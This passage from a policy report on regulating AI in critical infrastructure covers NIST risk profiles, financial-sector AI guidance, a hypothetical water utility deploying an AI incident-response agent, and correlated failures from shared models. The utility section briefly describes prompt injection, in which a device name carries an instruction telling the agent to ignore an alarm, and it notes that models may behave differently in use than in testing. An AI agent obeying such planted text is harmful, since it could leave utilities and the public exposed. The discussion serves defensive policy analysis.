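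On the present evidence, voluntary rules and scarce resources probably explain most of the water failures, and the rules seem to have stayed voluntary because legal authority was weak. For pipelines, the main cause was probably that the regulator didn't use the power it had. Division by sector seems to have made both problems worse, because experience with the electricity standards didn't carry over to water or pipelines. But water has a low standing under both the American and European systems, which is hard to explain by the American structure.

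### What better sector rules could fix

A good sector regulator could fix most of the weaknesses that attackers used. If Congress gave EPA clear authority and small utilities more money, the agency could make utilities take basic precautions, much as TSA does with critical pipelines.

Other problems are beyond any single sector regulator. EPA has no power over the manufacturers of controllers, can't inspect a contractor's work in other industries, and won't see the same attacker at a port unless another agency tells it. Skritaite and colleagues describe a 2021 attack on a Norwegian software supplier that reached the networks of 200 municipal water companies, although the water kept flowing. A water regulator could tell the 200 companies to choose their suppliers more carefully, but that would be a slow and indirect way to improve one supplier's security.

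The EU regulates manufacturers through a separate horizontal law, the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which covers products with digital components. The act will require manufacturers to sell products with secure default settings, and most of its duties start in December 2027. NIS2 itself covers companies that manage other organizations' computer systems. American sector rules mostly reach these companies only through their customers.

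Legal coverage alone hasn't made these service companies secure. In Philippou and colleagues' survey, 43% of them hadn't tested their security in the past year and 45% took more than three months to fix critical flaws. Skritaite and colleagues write that many of the national authorities now responsible for these companies lack the necessary expertise. A horizontal law gives regulators power over companies that a sectoral system misses, but the regulators still have to learn how those companies work.

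### How far the lesson carries over to AI

Some of this lesson applies to AI. An industry regulator told to handle AI will need clear legal authority, technical staff and binding rules, or its advice will probably have as little effect as TSA's old pipeline guidelines. Small deployers will struggle with AI rules as small utilities do with cybersecurity. A horizontal law wouldn't remove either problem.

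The analogy is weaker on speed. Water utilities run controllers for decades, so a rule that takes five years to write can still be useful. The electricity standards took more than six years to fully address GAO's warning about low-impact systems. AI developers replace their models within months, and a developer that hosts its own model can change it without the utility doing anything. A detailed rule about one generation of models could be out of date before it takes effect. TSA's switch to performance-based requirements looks like the better precedent, though the regulator would need a way to test whether a new model still achieves the required result.

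AI also differs from water in its number of suppliers, which may make it easier to regulate. No agency can closely inspect 150,000 water systems, but only a few companies train the most capable general-purpose models. A small expert office could examine them all, and the companies can afford to comply. The shortages of money and staff that explain many of the problems in the water sector therefore matter less when regulating AI developers. However, the effects of one developer's mistake can spread further than those of a bad password at one utility.

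The biggest difference may be in what regulators know. At Colonial and the water utilities, the right precautions had long been understood, and the difficulty was getting companies to take them. Some AI precautions are also well understood, such as limiting what an automated agent is allowed to do. But developers still have no reliable way to stop every hidden instruction on a web page from misleading an agent, or to prove that a model will behave in use as it did in testing, so regulators cannot yet require measures that would do either.

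## What does an AI risk profile for a sector contain, and what can it require?

An AI risk profile adapts a general list of good practices for managing AI to one industry, use or technology. A profile can't require anything by itself, but it gains force when a regulator, a customer or a court relies on it. American banks are much more likely to face that than American water utilities.

### The general framework

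Most US profiles build on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in January 2023. NIST does research and writes standards but doesn't regulate companies, and the framework is voluntary for any organization that builds or uses AI.

The core of the framework is a list of 72 outcomes. Each describes something that a well-run organization would have done or would have in place, and NIST sorts them into four functions:

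- Govern has 19 outcomes about how the organization runs itself. It knows which AI systems it uses, makes particular people responsible for them, and has policies for products from outside suppliers.
- Map has 18 outcomes about the setting. The organization writes down what a system is for, who depends on it and what harm it could do.
- Measure has 22 outcomes about testing, which covers accuracy, safety, security, privacy and fairness, and continues after the system is in use.
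- Manage has 13 outcomes about decisions. The organization decides whether to use the system at all, deals with the worst risks first and keeps a way to switch it off.

The framework sets no minimum standard that a system must meet. One Measure outcome is that the organization has evaluated and documented a system's security, but NIST doesn't specify how secure the system should be. It leaves each organization to decide, since an error rate that is fine for recommending films would be intolerable for dosing chlorine. Two utilities could follow the whole framework and reach opposite decisions about the same product. The 2018 water law has the same weakness.

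NIST is revising version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Anyone writing a profile today may have to update it when the new version appears.

### How a profile adapts the framework

A profile under the NIST framework can cover one use, such as hiring, or a technology that many industries share, such as large language models. An organization can also write one profile of its current practices and another of its goals, then compare them. NIST sets no template, so the writer chooses the relevant outcomes and adds whatever detail the setting needs.

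The financial sector has gone furthest. On February 19, 2026, the Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which turns NIST's 72 outcomes into 230 control objectives. The law firm Taft (2026) lists some of them. One of NIST's Manage outcomes is that the organization regularly monitors risks from third-party resources, and the financial version breaks this into several controls, including one to monitor contracts and check that suppliers comply with them. NIST also has a Measure outcome on examining privacy risk, and one of the financial controls under it is a procedure for tracking customers' consent to the use of their data. An auditor could ask to see the contract reviews or the consent procedure.

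The law firm Cooley's summary, *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*, describes a questionnaire that helps an institution work out its stage of AI adoption. The framework groups its 230 controls by stage, so a small credit union that has just bought its first chatbot doesn't have to start with all of them.

In *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*, the U.S. Treasury credits a committee of financial regulators and an industry council with developing the framework. More than 100 financial institutions took part, according to the law firm Lowenstein's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*. Their involvement should make the controls practical, but it also gave the industry a say in how demanding those controls would be.

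The contract determines whether these controls reach the developer of a general-purpose model. If a bank's contract with a software vendor doesn't entitle the bank to know when the underlying model changes, monitoring that contract every week won't reveal a change.

### How voluntary guidance gains force

A regulator can write voluntary guidance into a rule, as TSA did when it based its proposed pipeline and rail requirements partly on NIST's cybersecurity framework, a separate and older document. Examiners can also use guidance informally. In *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026), the law firm ZwillGen calls the new financial framework "soft law" and expects it to come up in examinations, internal audits and contract negotiations, even where no regulator has formally adopted it.

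Contracts are the most direct way to bind a supplier. If a bank copies a control into its agreement with a vendor, the vendor is legally obliged to follow it. But the vendor has to agree to the terms, and it can only promise what its own supplier lets it deliver.

Someone harmed by an AI system could argue that a careful company would have followed the published guidance. A judge or jury may treat the guidance as evidence of what reasonable care requires, but doesn't have to. Crowell's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026) makes the same prediction about another NIST draft, the Cyber AI Profile, which adds AI priorities to the cybersecurity framework. Crowell is also a law firm, and law firms sell compliance advice, so they have some reason to expect guidance to matter.

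Legislatures can reward organizations for using a profile without requiring them to use it. Under the Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can avoid liability if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or a similar framework.

### Federal guidance from 2024 to 2026

NIST's generative AI profile, published in July 2024, covers a technology used in every industry. It lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including confident false answers, help with making weapons, and hidden flaws in components from other companies. It suggests more than 200 actions, each linked to an outcome in the general framework. Most of the risks concern what a model writes or shows to people. The profile has much less on agents that can change settings in other computer systems, which is what a utility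 would now be buying.

NIST wrote that profile under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the order also directed the sector risk management agencies to assess the risks of AI in their industries. In December 2024 GAO reported that none of the assessments had fully measured how likely each harm was and how bad it would be. President Trump revoked the order the following month.

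The Department of Homeland Security's November 2024 framework divided responsibilities among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and governments. Developers, for example, would test their models for dangerous capabilities and build in security from the start, while operators would keep people involved in important decisions and monitor how the systems performed. It was the only one of these documents to give developers a detailed list of responsibilities to critical infrastructure, but it was voluntary. The department wrote it with an advisory board that included the heads of several leading AI companies, and two months later dismissed the members of all its advisory committees.

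CISA gave more practical advice in December 2025, when it and cybersecurity agencies from several allied countries published principles for using AI in operational technology. The agencies warned against letting language models make safety decisions. They preferred designs that send data out of the control network to the AI system, so that the AI has no permanent access to the network. They also advised operators to ask suppliers whether a product contains AI and whether the AI can be turned off.

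### The critical infrastructure profile

In April 2026 NIST announced a profile for critical infrastructure. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a short concept note, describes a single document for all 16 sectors, where a sectoral approach might have produced one for each. The profile would help operators choose risk management practices and then tell developers and vendors what they require in terms those companies can act on.

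A single profile makes sense for equipment that several sectors share. It could also set common definitions for terms that industries now use differently, which Sheh and Stanley list among its aims. But it is hard to write one text that suits both a nuclear plant and a town water system run by two operators. Sheh and Stanley say the profile will account for old equipment, scattered sites and limited resources, and will offer steps for organizations at any level of expertise.

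They also want the profile to cover the need for "deterministic behavior", meaning that the same input always produces the same result. Language models are poorly suited to this because they can respond differently to the same alarm on different days. Even a repeatable answer can be wrong. An operator could put ordinary software with fixed rules between the model and the equipment. If the model proposed opening a valve when the pressure was too high, the software would block the command.

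NIST doesn't appear to have published a draft of its profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure by early December 2026. Its AI program page listed none when the agency updated it on September 30. NIST has been collecting comments from a group that anyone can join, according to its *Concept Note*. ANSI, which coordinates voluntary standards in the United States, lists water among the sectors that the profile is for in *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

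So operators have a plan for a profile and several related documents, none of them binding:

| Document | Date | Status in December 2026 | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's general framework | January 2023 | In use, under revision | Any AI, any industry |
| NIST's generative AI profile | July 2024 | Published | Generative AI, any industry |
| Homeland Security's roles framework | November 2024 | Published, advisory board dismissed | AI in critical infrastructure |
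| CISA's joint principles | December 2025 | Published | AI in operational technology |
| Financial sector framework | February 2026 | Published | AI in financial firms |
| NIST's critical infrastructure profile | Announced April 2026 | No draft found | AI in all critical infrastructure sectors |

### What bank examiners can ask

A non-binding document can matter a lot when a regulator visits regularly, as it does with banks. Since 2011, bank supervisors have had guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank loses money or breaks the law because a model is wrong or because staff misuse it. Banks took the guidance seriously enough that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) had to decide whether it was legally a rule. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, recalls that GAO decided it was. Under the law in question, that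 meant the agencies should have submitted the guidance to Congress, but it didn't make the guidance enforceable.

Three federal bank regulators, including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), replaced the guidance in April 2026. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new version covers quantitative models that use statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. That includes credit-scoring models but not generative AI or AI agents, because the regulators consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". The regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they promise not to criticize a bank for failing to follow it.

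The exclusion is reasonable because banks can't check a chatbot against known outcomes as they can a credit model. But it means the most established guidance no longer covers the newest systems. The American Banker piece argues that dropping an unsuitable framework was right and that the risk is having no replacement.

The OCC published part of a replacement on November 4, 2026. OCC (2026) calls AI "super intelligence" throughout, following a September executive order that changed the federal government's term. It lists 16 topics for examiners to consider, including testing, cybersecurity, human oversight and suppliers. Its main principle is that controls should get stronger as the consequences of failure get worse, however simple the technology. For example, a basic agent that can send payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos.

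Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists what a bank may write down before putting an agent to work: what it is for, which data and systems it can reach, who can start it, and when a person has to step in. These steps are optional, since the law firm notes that the OCC's document creates no new expectations or enforceable standards for banks.

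Still, a bank that can't answer an examiner's questions about its own agent is at risk, because the OCC can already act against unsafe practices. Examiners had begun asking such questions before the new document appeared. Tolomia (2026, *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*) reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were raising AI governance, vendor risk and "kill switches" in routine examinations. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, got their own set of questions and risk tiers in September, according to Pape (2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

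Examiners can question a bank about its suppliers, but the bank still has to get the answers from the suppliers. Four federal agencies have proposed new guidance on banks' relationships with third parties, and in November they extended the public comment period (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

### A water utility buys an AI agent

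The first use that Sheh and Stanley list for AI in critical infrastructure is an agent that responds to cyber incidents on its own. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) explains why utilities deserve extra care. When a bank's model fails, a customer might get an unneeded fraud alert, but when a water utility's AI control system fails, the pipes could run dry. This comparison is right about water but slightly understates the risk at banks, whose agents can move money.

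Suppose a utility serving 80,000 people buys such an agent from a security vendor, which runs the product on a general-purpose model rented from a developer. The agent reads the utility's network activity logs and can alert staff, lock a user account or cut a connection.

At 2 a.m. the agent detects an unfamiliar server copying the program from a controller at a water tower, much as attackers did in spring 2026. Cutting the connection could stop an attack before the intruder changes anything. But the server might belong to a contractor making an emergency repair, or the utility might need the same connection to control the pump.

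The utility can prepare for a night like this by working through the four functions, but it can't do everything alone:

| Function | What the utility can do alone | What it needs from the vendor | What only the developer can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Put someone in charge of the agent, list all controllers and modems, train staff to run pumps by hand | Contract terms on data, support and notice of changes | Warning before it changes or withdraws the model |
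| Map | Work out what each possible action would do to the water supply | The name of the model and a full list of what the agent can access | The model's known weaknesses and the limits of the developer's tests |
| Measure | Rehearse past attacks, count false alarms and missed attacks | A safe copy to test and records of the agent's decisions | Large-scale test results and checks for behavior hidden during training |
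| Manage | Restrict the agent to alerts, disconnect it, go back to manual control | Narrower permissions and fixed rules that block dangerous commands | A repair to the model itself |

The last column covers the case where the developer runs the model. If the vendor runs a model whose weights anyone can download, it can keep the same version for years and retrain it when something goes wrong. The utility would then depend less on the developer, but the vendor would need the skills to find and fix the model's flaws.

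Under Govern, the utility's first job is to find every connection to its equipment, including modems like the unrecorded ones in the July 2026 attacks. This has little to do with AI, but an agent can't monitor a connection it hasn't been told about. The 2026 draft of NIST's long-standing *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* now discusses water systems and gives fuller advice on keeping track of equipment. The utility can also decide on its own that the agent may lock an office computer without asking but may never change a pump's settings.

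The utility's staff are best placed to do much of the mapping because they know things no developer would. For example, losing remote control of a pump until morning would only be a nuisance with a full water tower, but it could cause a dangerous loss of pressure at a station with no storage behind it.

However, the staff don't know how the model handles text written by an attacker. The agent reads network records, which an intruder can influence, for instance by giving a device a name that contains an instruction to ignore the alarm. The developer may have measured how often its model follows such instructions. The vendor can add filters, but they won't catch every attack.

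Measuring is the hardest part for a small organization. Suppose the utility runs 50 realistic drills and the agent handles all of them correctly. The utility can then be 95% confident only that the agent fails less than about 6% of the time. To show that it fails less than once in a thousand incidents, the utility would need about 3,000 drills without a mistake. Both figures assume that the drills resemble real attacks, and attackers will look for situations that nobody has rehearsed. A developer or vendor can run thousands of tests and spread the cost over all its customers. Test results may stop being valid when the developer updates the model, and the utility might not notice the update.

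The utility has the most control under Manage. It could let the agent send only alerts for the first few months, then allow actions that staff can easily reverse, such as locking an account. An alert-only agent also fits CISA's advice to send data out of the control network. An agent that can cut connections inside the network needs a way in, and an attacker who took over the agent could use the same route. NIST will have to reconcile this advice with its own first example.

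One of NIST's Manage outcomes is to consider alternatives that don't use AI. If a utility's controllers still have default passwords, changing those passwords and removing unneeded modems would probably be cheaper than an AI agent and do more good.

If the agent obeyed an attacker's hidden instruction, the utility could disconnect it and run the pumps by hand, but it couldn't repair the model or warn the vendor's other customers. Nobody has yet settled who should do what in such a case. After a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants, NIST listed clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users among its areas for future work (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026).

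A critical infrastructure profile would help this utility mainly by giving it a good list of questions to ask its vendor. A single city has little bargaining power with a vendor, and less with a developer it has no contract with. But if thousands of operators in several sectors asked the same questions, a vendor could answer them once for everybody, and it would lose more sales by refusing. This is probably the best argument for one profile covering all the sectors.

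The utility could still skip all of this, since EPA has no binding cybersecurity rules that could make it follow a profile. The developer could also ignore the questions, although some state laws now require the largest developers to publish general safety information.

### Does anyone follow voluntary frameworks?

The closest precedent is NIST's cybersecurity framework, first published in 2014. According to a summary of an early GAO report by PubKGroup, which follows government contracting, most sectors had taken some steps towards using the framework, but none of the federal agencies responsible for them had an adequate measure of how many organizations had adopted it. Agency officials said this was because the framework was voluntary. Officials and industry representatives also said that organizations had too little money, too few skills, other requirements that got in the way, and more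 urgent priorities.

In 2022, GAO was still asking agencies to determine how widely their sectors used the framework. The agencies for three of the 16 sectors had done so, those for four more had started, and those for the other nine had not started.

This doesn't show that the cybersecurity framework failed. Many companies use it, and TSA could build on it because the industry already knew it. But for most sectors the government couldn't tell whether voluntary guidance was reaching the companies that needed it, so it had little basis for deciding whether a binding rule was necessary.

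An AI profile could easily repeat this. NIST collects examples of organizations using its AI framework, but the organizations that volunteer are probably the best prepared, and the examples don't show whether the framework prevented any harm. The financial framework has been out for less than a year, and there is no good public evidence yet on whether it has made banks' AI safer. Predictions that examiners and auditors will rely on it come mostly from law firms.

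Pendleton and colleagues compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cyber threats they still struggle with. They want safeguards in place before changing course becomes too expensive. If they are right, waiting years to learn whether operators use a profile would make problems more expensive to fix.

A regulator could get better measures from simple questions, asking each operator whether it has a list of its AI agents, whether it has practiced switching them off, and whether its supplier told it about the last model change. Answers to the third question would also show how often information from developers reaches operators. Bank examiners could collect the answers during visits they already make. EPA would have to run a separate survey, because the next risk assessment certificates under the 2018 water law aren't due until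 2030, and the law doesn't require them to mention AI.

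## Can sector regulators manage many industries' dependence on the same few models?

Sector regulators can manage part of their industries' dependence on the same few models. A regulator can ask the companies it supervises which models they use and make them prepare to work without AI. But it usually can't tell how many other industries rely on the same model, which determines whether a flaw in that model causes a single failure or correlated failures across much of the economy.

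### Ten sectors and one model

Suppose ten sectors each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in a given year. In one case, every sector uses its own separately built system, so the failures are independent. In the other, all ten use the same model, which has a 1% chance of a flaw that makes it fail in every sector.

| | Ten independent systems | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a particular sector fails | 1% | 1% |
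| Expected number of failures | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one sector fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that five or more fail together | 2.4 in 100 million | 1% |

The last row gives the chance that five or more of the ten sectors fail together. With independent systems, the chance that one particular set of five fails while the other five don't is 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁵. There are 252 such sets, so the chance that exactly five sectors fail is about 2.4 in 100 million, and the chance of six or more failures adds almost nothing. The shared model makes a failure of that size about 400,000 times more likely.

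Each regulator would correctly report a 1% risk in both cases, and the ten reports would add up to 0.1 expected failures in both, so no one could tell the cases apart from the reports alone. Experience wouldn't help much either, because a country that relied on the shared model for 50 years would have a 60% chance of never seeing a failure.

Failures that hit several sectors at once are harder to recover from because sectors depend on one another. A hospital whose systems fail in an ordinary week can still count on power, water and its bank, but if all four fail in the same week, each loses services it needs to recover, and they compete for the same technicians.

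### What the example leaves out

Real sectors fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose only a tenth of each sector's risk comes from a flaw they all share, and the rest is specific to that sector. The chance of five or more failures is then about 1 in 1,000, or about 40,000 times the independent figure, and nearly all of that risk comes from the shared flaw.

The same flaw also won't do the same damage everywhere. If it causes a serious failure in each sector only half the time, the chance of serious failures in five or more sectors falls from 1% to about 0.6%. How a vendor adapts the model could also affect the damage. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that systems built on one model treated people more alike when developers left the model fixed and trained only a simple final step than when they fine-tuned the model itself.

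If staff in each sector also catch this mistake four times out of five, the chance of five or more failures drops to about 3 in 10,000. That figure assumes each sector's staff succeed or fail independently, but a wrong answer that convinces a bank's staff may also convince a hospital's.

Companies' fallback plans can also conflict. If every company that uses one developer plans to switch to the same second developer, the second may not have enough computing capacity. A sector regulator could therefore approve a plan that would fail if companies in other sectors switched at the same time. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record a related concern among financial firms that the concentration of computing capacity and specialist expertise could limit their response to a disruption.

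### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Several studies suggest that mistakes by different developers' models often coincide, though how often depends on the measurement. Companies' use of different suppliers should therefore reassure regulators less than it would if those mistakes were unrelated.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these studies, used two public leaderboards with answers from 349 and 71 models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. It compared models only on questions that both got wrong, so that two good models would not count as similar just because both were right. On the smaller leaderboard, where each question had three wrong answers, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On the larger one, they did so 42% of the time, against about 13% by chance. Models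 from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring. Each employer used a model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably bad fits for the job, so not all of the difference is harmful.

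The pattern is similar in forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to predict the outcomes of 568 questions from a forecasting website. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in pattern. Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Part of the gap may come from the measure, which subtracts the outcome from the forecast, so any two forecasters surprised by the same event look alike. The models tested are also old by now.

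Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, worked out how much protection several imperfectly correlated models give. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and split each model's trades into two parts. One part pushed the price towards the asset's true value, and the other was left over. If σ² is the variance of one model's leftover part, ρ is the average correlation between models and N is the number of models, then:

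Variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding models shrinks only the first term. In the data, one model's variance was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010. Eight independent models would have cut the variance to about 0.003, but by this formula eight correlated ones leave it at about 0.011. The correlation rose with the models' general ability. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to the correlation.

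Ross and colleagues also simulated markets that each mixed one family of models with traders who bought and sold at random. With accurate information, more AI traders brought the price closer to the true value. The researchers then gave every AI trader the same false commentary, which valued the asset at 25–30% below its displayed value. When all the traders were AI, the average pricing error reached five to seven times that of a market of random traders. The commentary instructed the models to trade on the false estimate, so the test is closer to a deliberate attack than to ordinary market stress. Still, it shows how a model that stabilizes a market can destabilize it when every copy acts on the same false information.

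Other results don't fit the idea that better models always become more alike. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared how models' responses deviated across 62 tasks. Several weaker models had nearly the same pattern, with an average correlation of 0.90, but the two best, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12.

The most serious challenge comes from *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), which reanalyzed the leaderboard data that Kim and colleagues had used. Two models may fail the same questions because those questions are hard, just as two students can fail the same exam questions without copying. When Jo and colleagues allowed for each question's difficulty, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative.

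But they had to estimate how hard each question was from the models' own answers. When they used only OpenAI's models, which probably share a lot of design and data, the method treated the models' common mistakes as hard questions, so those models also seemed unrelated. Similarity is therefore difficult to measure precisely when all the available models are similar.

This dispute matters less to a regulator than to a researcher, because if five industries' models fail on the same hard problem, the failures still coincide. It matters more when choosing a remedy, since buying from a second developer won't help with a problem that no current model can solve. People may also have struggled with the same problem before AI.

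### How few suppliers are there?

No public figure shows how many hospitals, utilities and banks depend on the same model. The nearest evidence is in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), which uses data from companies that manage their spending through Ramp, a financial software company. In August 2026, 43.8% of them paid Anthropic, 39.8% paid OpenAI, and at most 3.6% used open-source models. Ramp's customers aren't a random sample of American businesses, and a company that uses Claude only through another vendor's software wouldn't be counted as paying Anthropic.

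The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports a survey of 100 executives at large companies by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in OpenAI. OpenAI received about 56% of the companies' spending on models, and the executives expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to take a combined 89% in 2026. The firm's own *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* also cites a panel of about 1,000 companies. About 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic, so roughly 40% or more must have used both. Those companies may have a ready alternative if one developer fails, unless they use the two for different jobs.

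Finance has the best official data. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, the three most common model providers made up 44% of all the model providers that firms named, and the three most common cloud providers made up 73% of the cloud providers. Two banks could therefore use different models and still depend on the same cloud provider. In the 2026 survey, 53% of the systems that firms considered most important used AI from outside suppliers (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

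A shared developer can also cause trouble without making any mistake. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) pointed out that a developer can withdraw access to its model, which could be catastrophic for businesses built on it.

### Change Healthcare

Two failures in 2024 show what happens when many organizations depend on one company. Regulators faced much the same problem as they do with general-purpose AI models, though neither failure involved one.

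Change Healthcare, part of UnitedHealth Group, handles payments between insurers and doctors and hospitals. It was the largest processor of medical claims in the United States, according to HealthExec's *Feds make it official*. In February 2024 a criminal group got in through a remote-access portal that had no second login check, much as attackers had at Colonial Pipeline. The group spent nine days moving through the network and copying data before releasing ransomware, according to CyberInsider's *Change Healthcare revises breach impact to 192.7 million individuals*.

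When Change's claims payments stopped, hospitals and medical practices across the country lost income, though they had not been attacked themselves. The American Medical Association said some practices were close to bankruptcy, according to Healthcare Finance News' *190 million people affected by Change Healthcare cyberattack, says UHG*. Most systems were back by late April, but *Change Healthcare cyberattack and outage* (2024, updated June 2026), from the family doctors' association AAFP, says practices still face financial and legal effects. The attackers took data on about 193 million people.

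Change was a supplier within the sector regulator's reach. In a letter three weeks after the attack, the health department, HHS (2024), noted that its privacy and security rules covered claims clearinghouses and companies that handle patient data for others. It then opened an investigation into whether Change had complied. An inspection before the attack might have found the portal.

But the rules covered how each company protected health information and didn't limit how much of the industry could depend on one processor. The Justice Department sued in 2022 to stop UnitedHealth from buying Change and lost. That case was about competition and rivals' data, and nobody was assessing what would happen to hospitals if Change went offline.

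### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the core of the Windows operating system, so a serious fault in it can crash the whole computer. On July 19, 2024, the company sent its customers a small file of new rules for detecting attacks. One rule checked a 21st item of data, but the software supplied only 20. The software tried to read the missing item and crashed the computers.

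CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why nobody noticed that the 21st item was missing. In the tests, the 21st position held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the software never had to look at the item. The program that checked new files also assumed there would be 21 items.

CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. By then it had reached about 8.5 million devices. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that this was less than 1% of Windows machines but noted that many belonged to organizations running critical services. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that airlines grounded flights, broadcasters went off the air, and customers couldn't reach some health and banking services. About 99% of CrowdStrike's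 Windows software was running again by July 29.

CrowdStrike started releasing these files in stages, and gave customers more control over when they arrived, only after the crashes. If it had first sent the file to 1% of the affected machines and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed.

### What could a regulator have done beforehand?

| | Change Healthcare | CrowdStrike | A general-purpose model |
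|---|---|---|---|
| Could a sector regulator inspect the supplier? | Yes, HHS could | Most of the regulators concerned couldn't | Usually not |
| Was the weakness easy to find? | Yes, a portal with no second login check | No, CrowdStrike's own tests missed it | Some are, but testing can't rule out hidden flaws |
| What could a regulator order companies in its sector to do? | Keep a second way to send claims | Keep essential work going without the affected computers | Keep a manual process or a tested second model |
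| What could only the supplier do? | Secure the portal | Release updates in stages | Repair the model and release changes in stages |

Sector regulators are strongest in the third row. A bank supervisor that makes banks practice working without their computers doesn't need to know whether ransomware, a bad update or a war will cause the outage. The supervisor also knows which services customers can't go a day without.

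But a fallback is useful only if someone realizes it is needed. CrowdStrike's failure was obvious within minutes because the computers stopped. A faulty model can keep giving fluent answers, so a bank might see a few odd loan decisions and a hospital a few odd appointment schedules, with no obvious link between them. The attacks on water utilities were easier to connect because so many victims had the same controllers.

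Regulators could at least ask companies which models and versions they use, but many companies don't know. According to the Bank of England's February minutes, even financial firms know little about how models are designed or when they change, and have little control over updates, which often arrive at short notice.

### The case for a shared supplier

Using a shared supplier can still be the safer choice. Suppose the ten separate systems in the earlier example each had a 5% chance of failing each year, compared with 1% for the shared model. Sharing the model would cut the expected number of failures from 0.5 a year to 0.1, but it would raise the chance of five or more failing together from about 6 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. Whether sharing is better overall depends on how much more harm failures do when they happen together, which a single sector regulator is badly placed to judge.

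Using different models has drawbacks, too. A company that uses two models has to test both, and the second may be worse. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, employers made the best hires when they used the newest model from each developer, although those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen ones. But Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even when it is the most accurate choice for each user alone, because the group loses the benefit of a second opinion. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) studies the theoretical limits on training accurate models that don't fail together.

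Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that people exaggerate the danger of a single algorithm. Critics worry that if every employer uses the same one, some applicants will never get a job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that with 100 applicants and 90 jobs, ten people end up without work whichever algorithms employers use. Even with a shared algorithm, once one employer hires the top applicant, the next hires the runner-up. It may also be easier to find and correct unfairness in one algorithm than in the interaction of many.

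The argument about jobs is convincing but doesn't carry over to infrastructure. When applicants compete for a fixed number of jobs, one applicant's loss is another's gain. But any number of water plants can fail in the same week, and no other plant benefits when one does. The point about finding and fixing faults carries over better. CrowdStrike withdrew its bad file for everyone in 78 minutes, although customers still had to repair machines that had already crashed. Water utilities with exposed modems each had to find and disconnect their own. A developer that hosts its own model could correct a flaw for all its customers at once, if it knew about the flaw.

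Sector regulators can also look at many companies together. The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* describes the survey it runs every two years and a consortium with industry that is studying concentration among model providers. In June the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) recorded members' view that firms had few alternatives for models and computing power. In November, the Bank's financial policy committee examined what could happen when many AI agents react to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The same month, the European Central Bank found that reliance on a few AI providers could expose financial institutions to the same risks even when they use AI for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial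 stability* (2026).

Finance is unusual in having authorities responsible for protecting the whole system as well as each bank, and some of them also have legal powers over shared technology suppliers. American water utilities have nothing comparable. The Bank of England's survey covers only financial firms, so if a widely used model failed, the survey could help estimate how many British banks were exposed, but it couldn't show whether their electricity and telephone companies relied on the same model.

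## Can sector rules reach harm that starts outside the sector?

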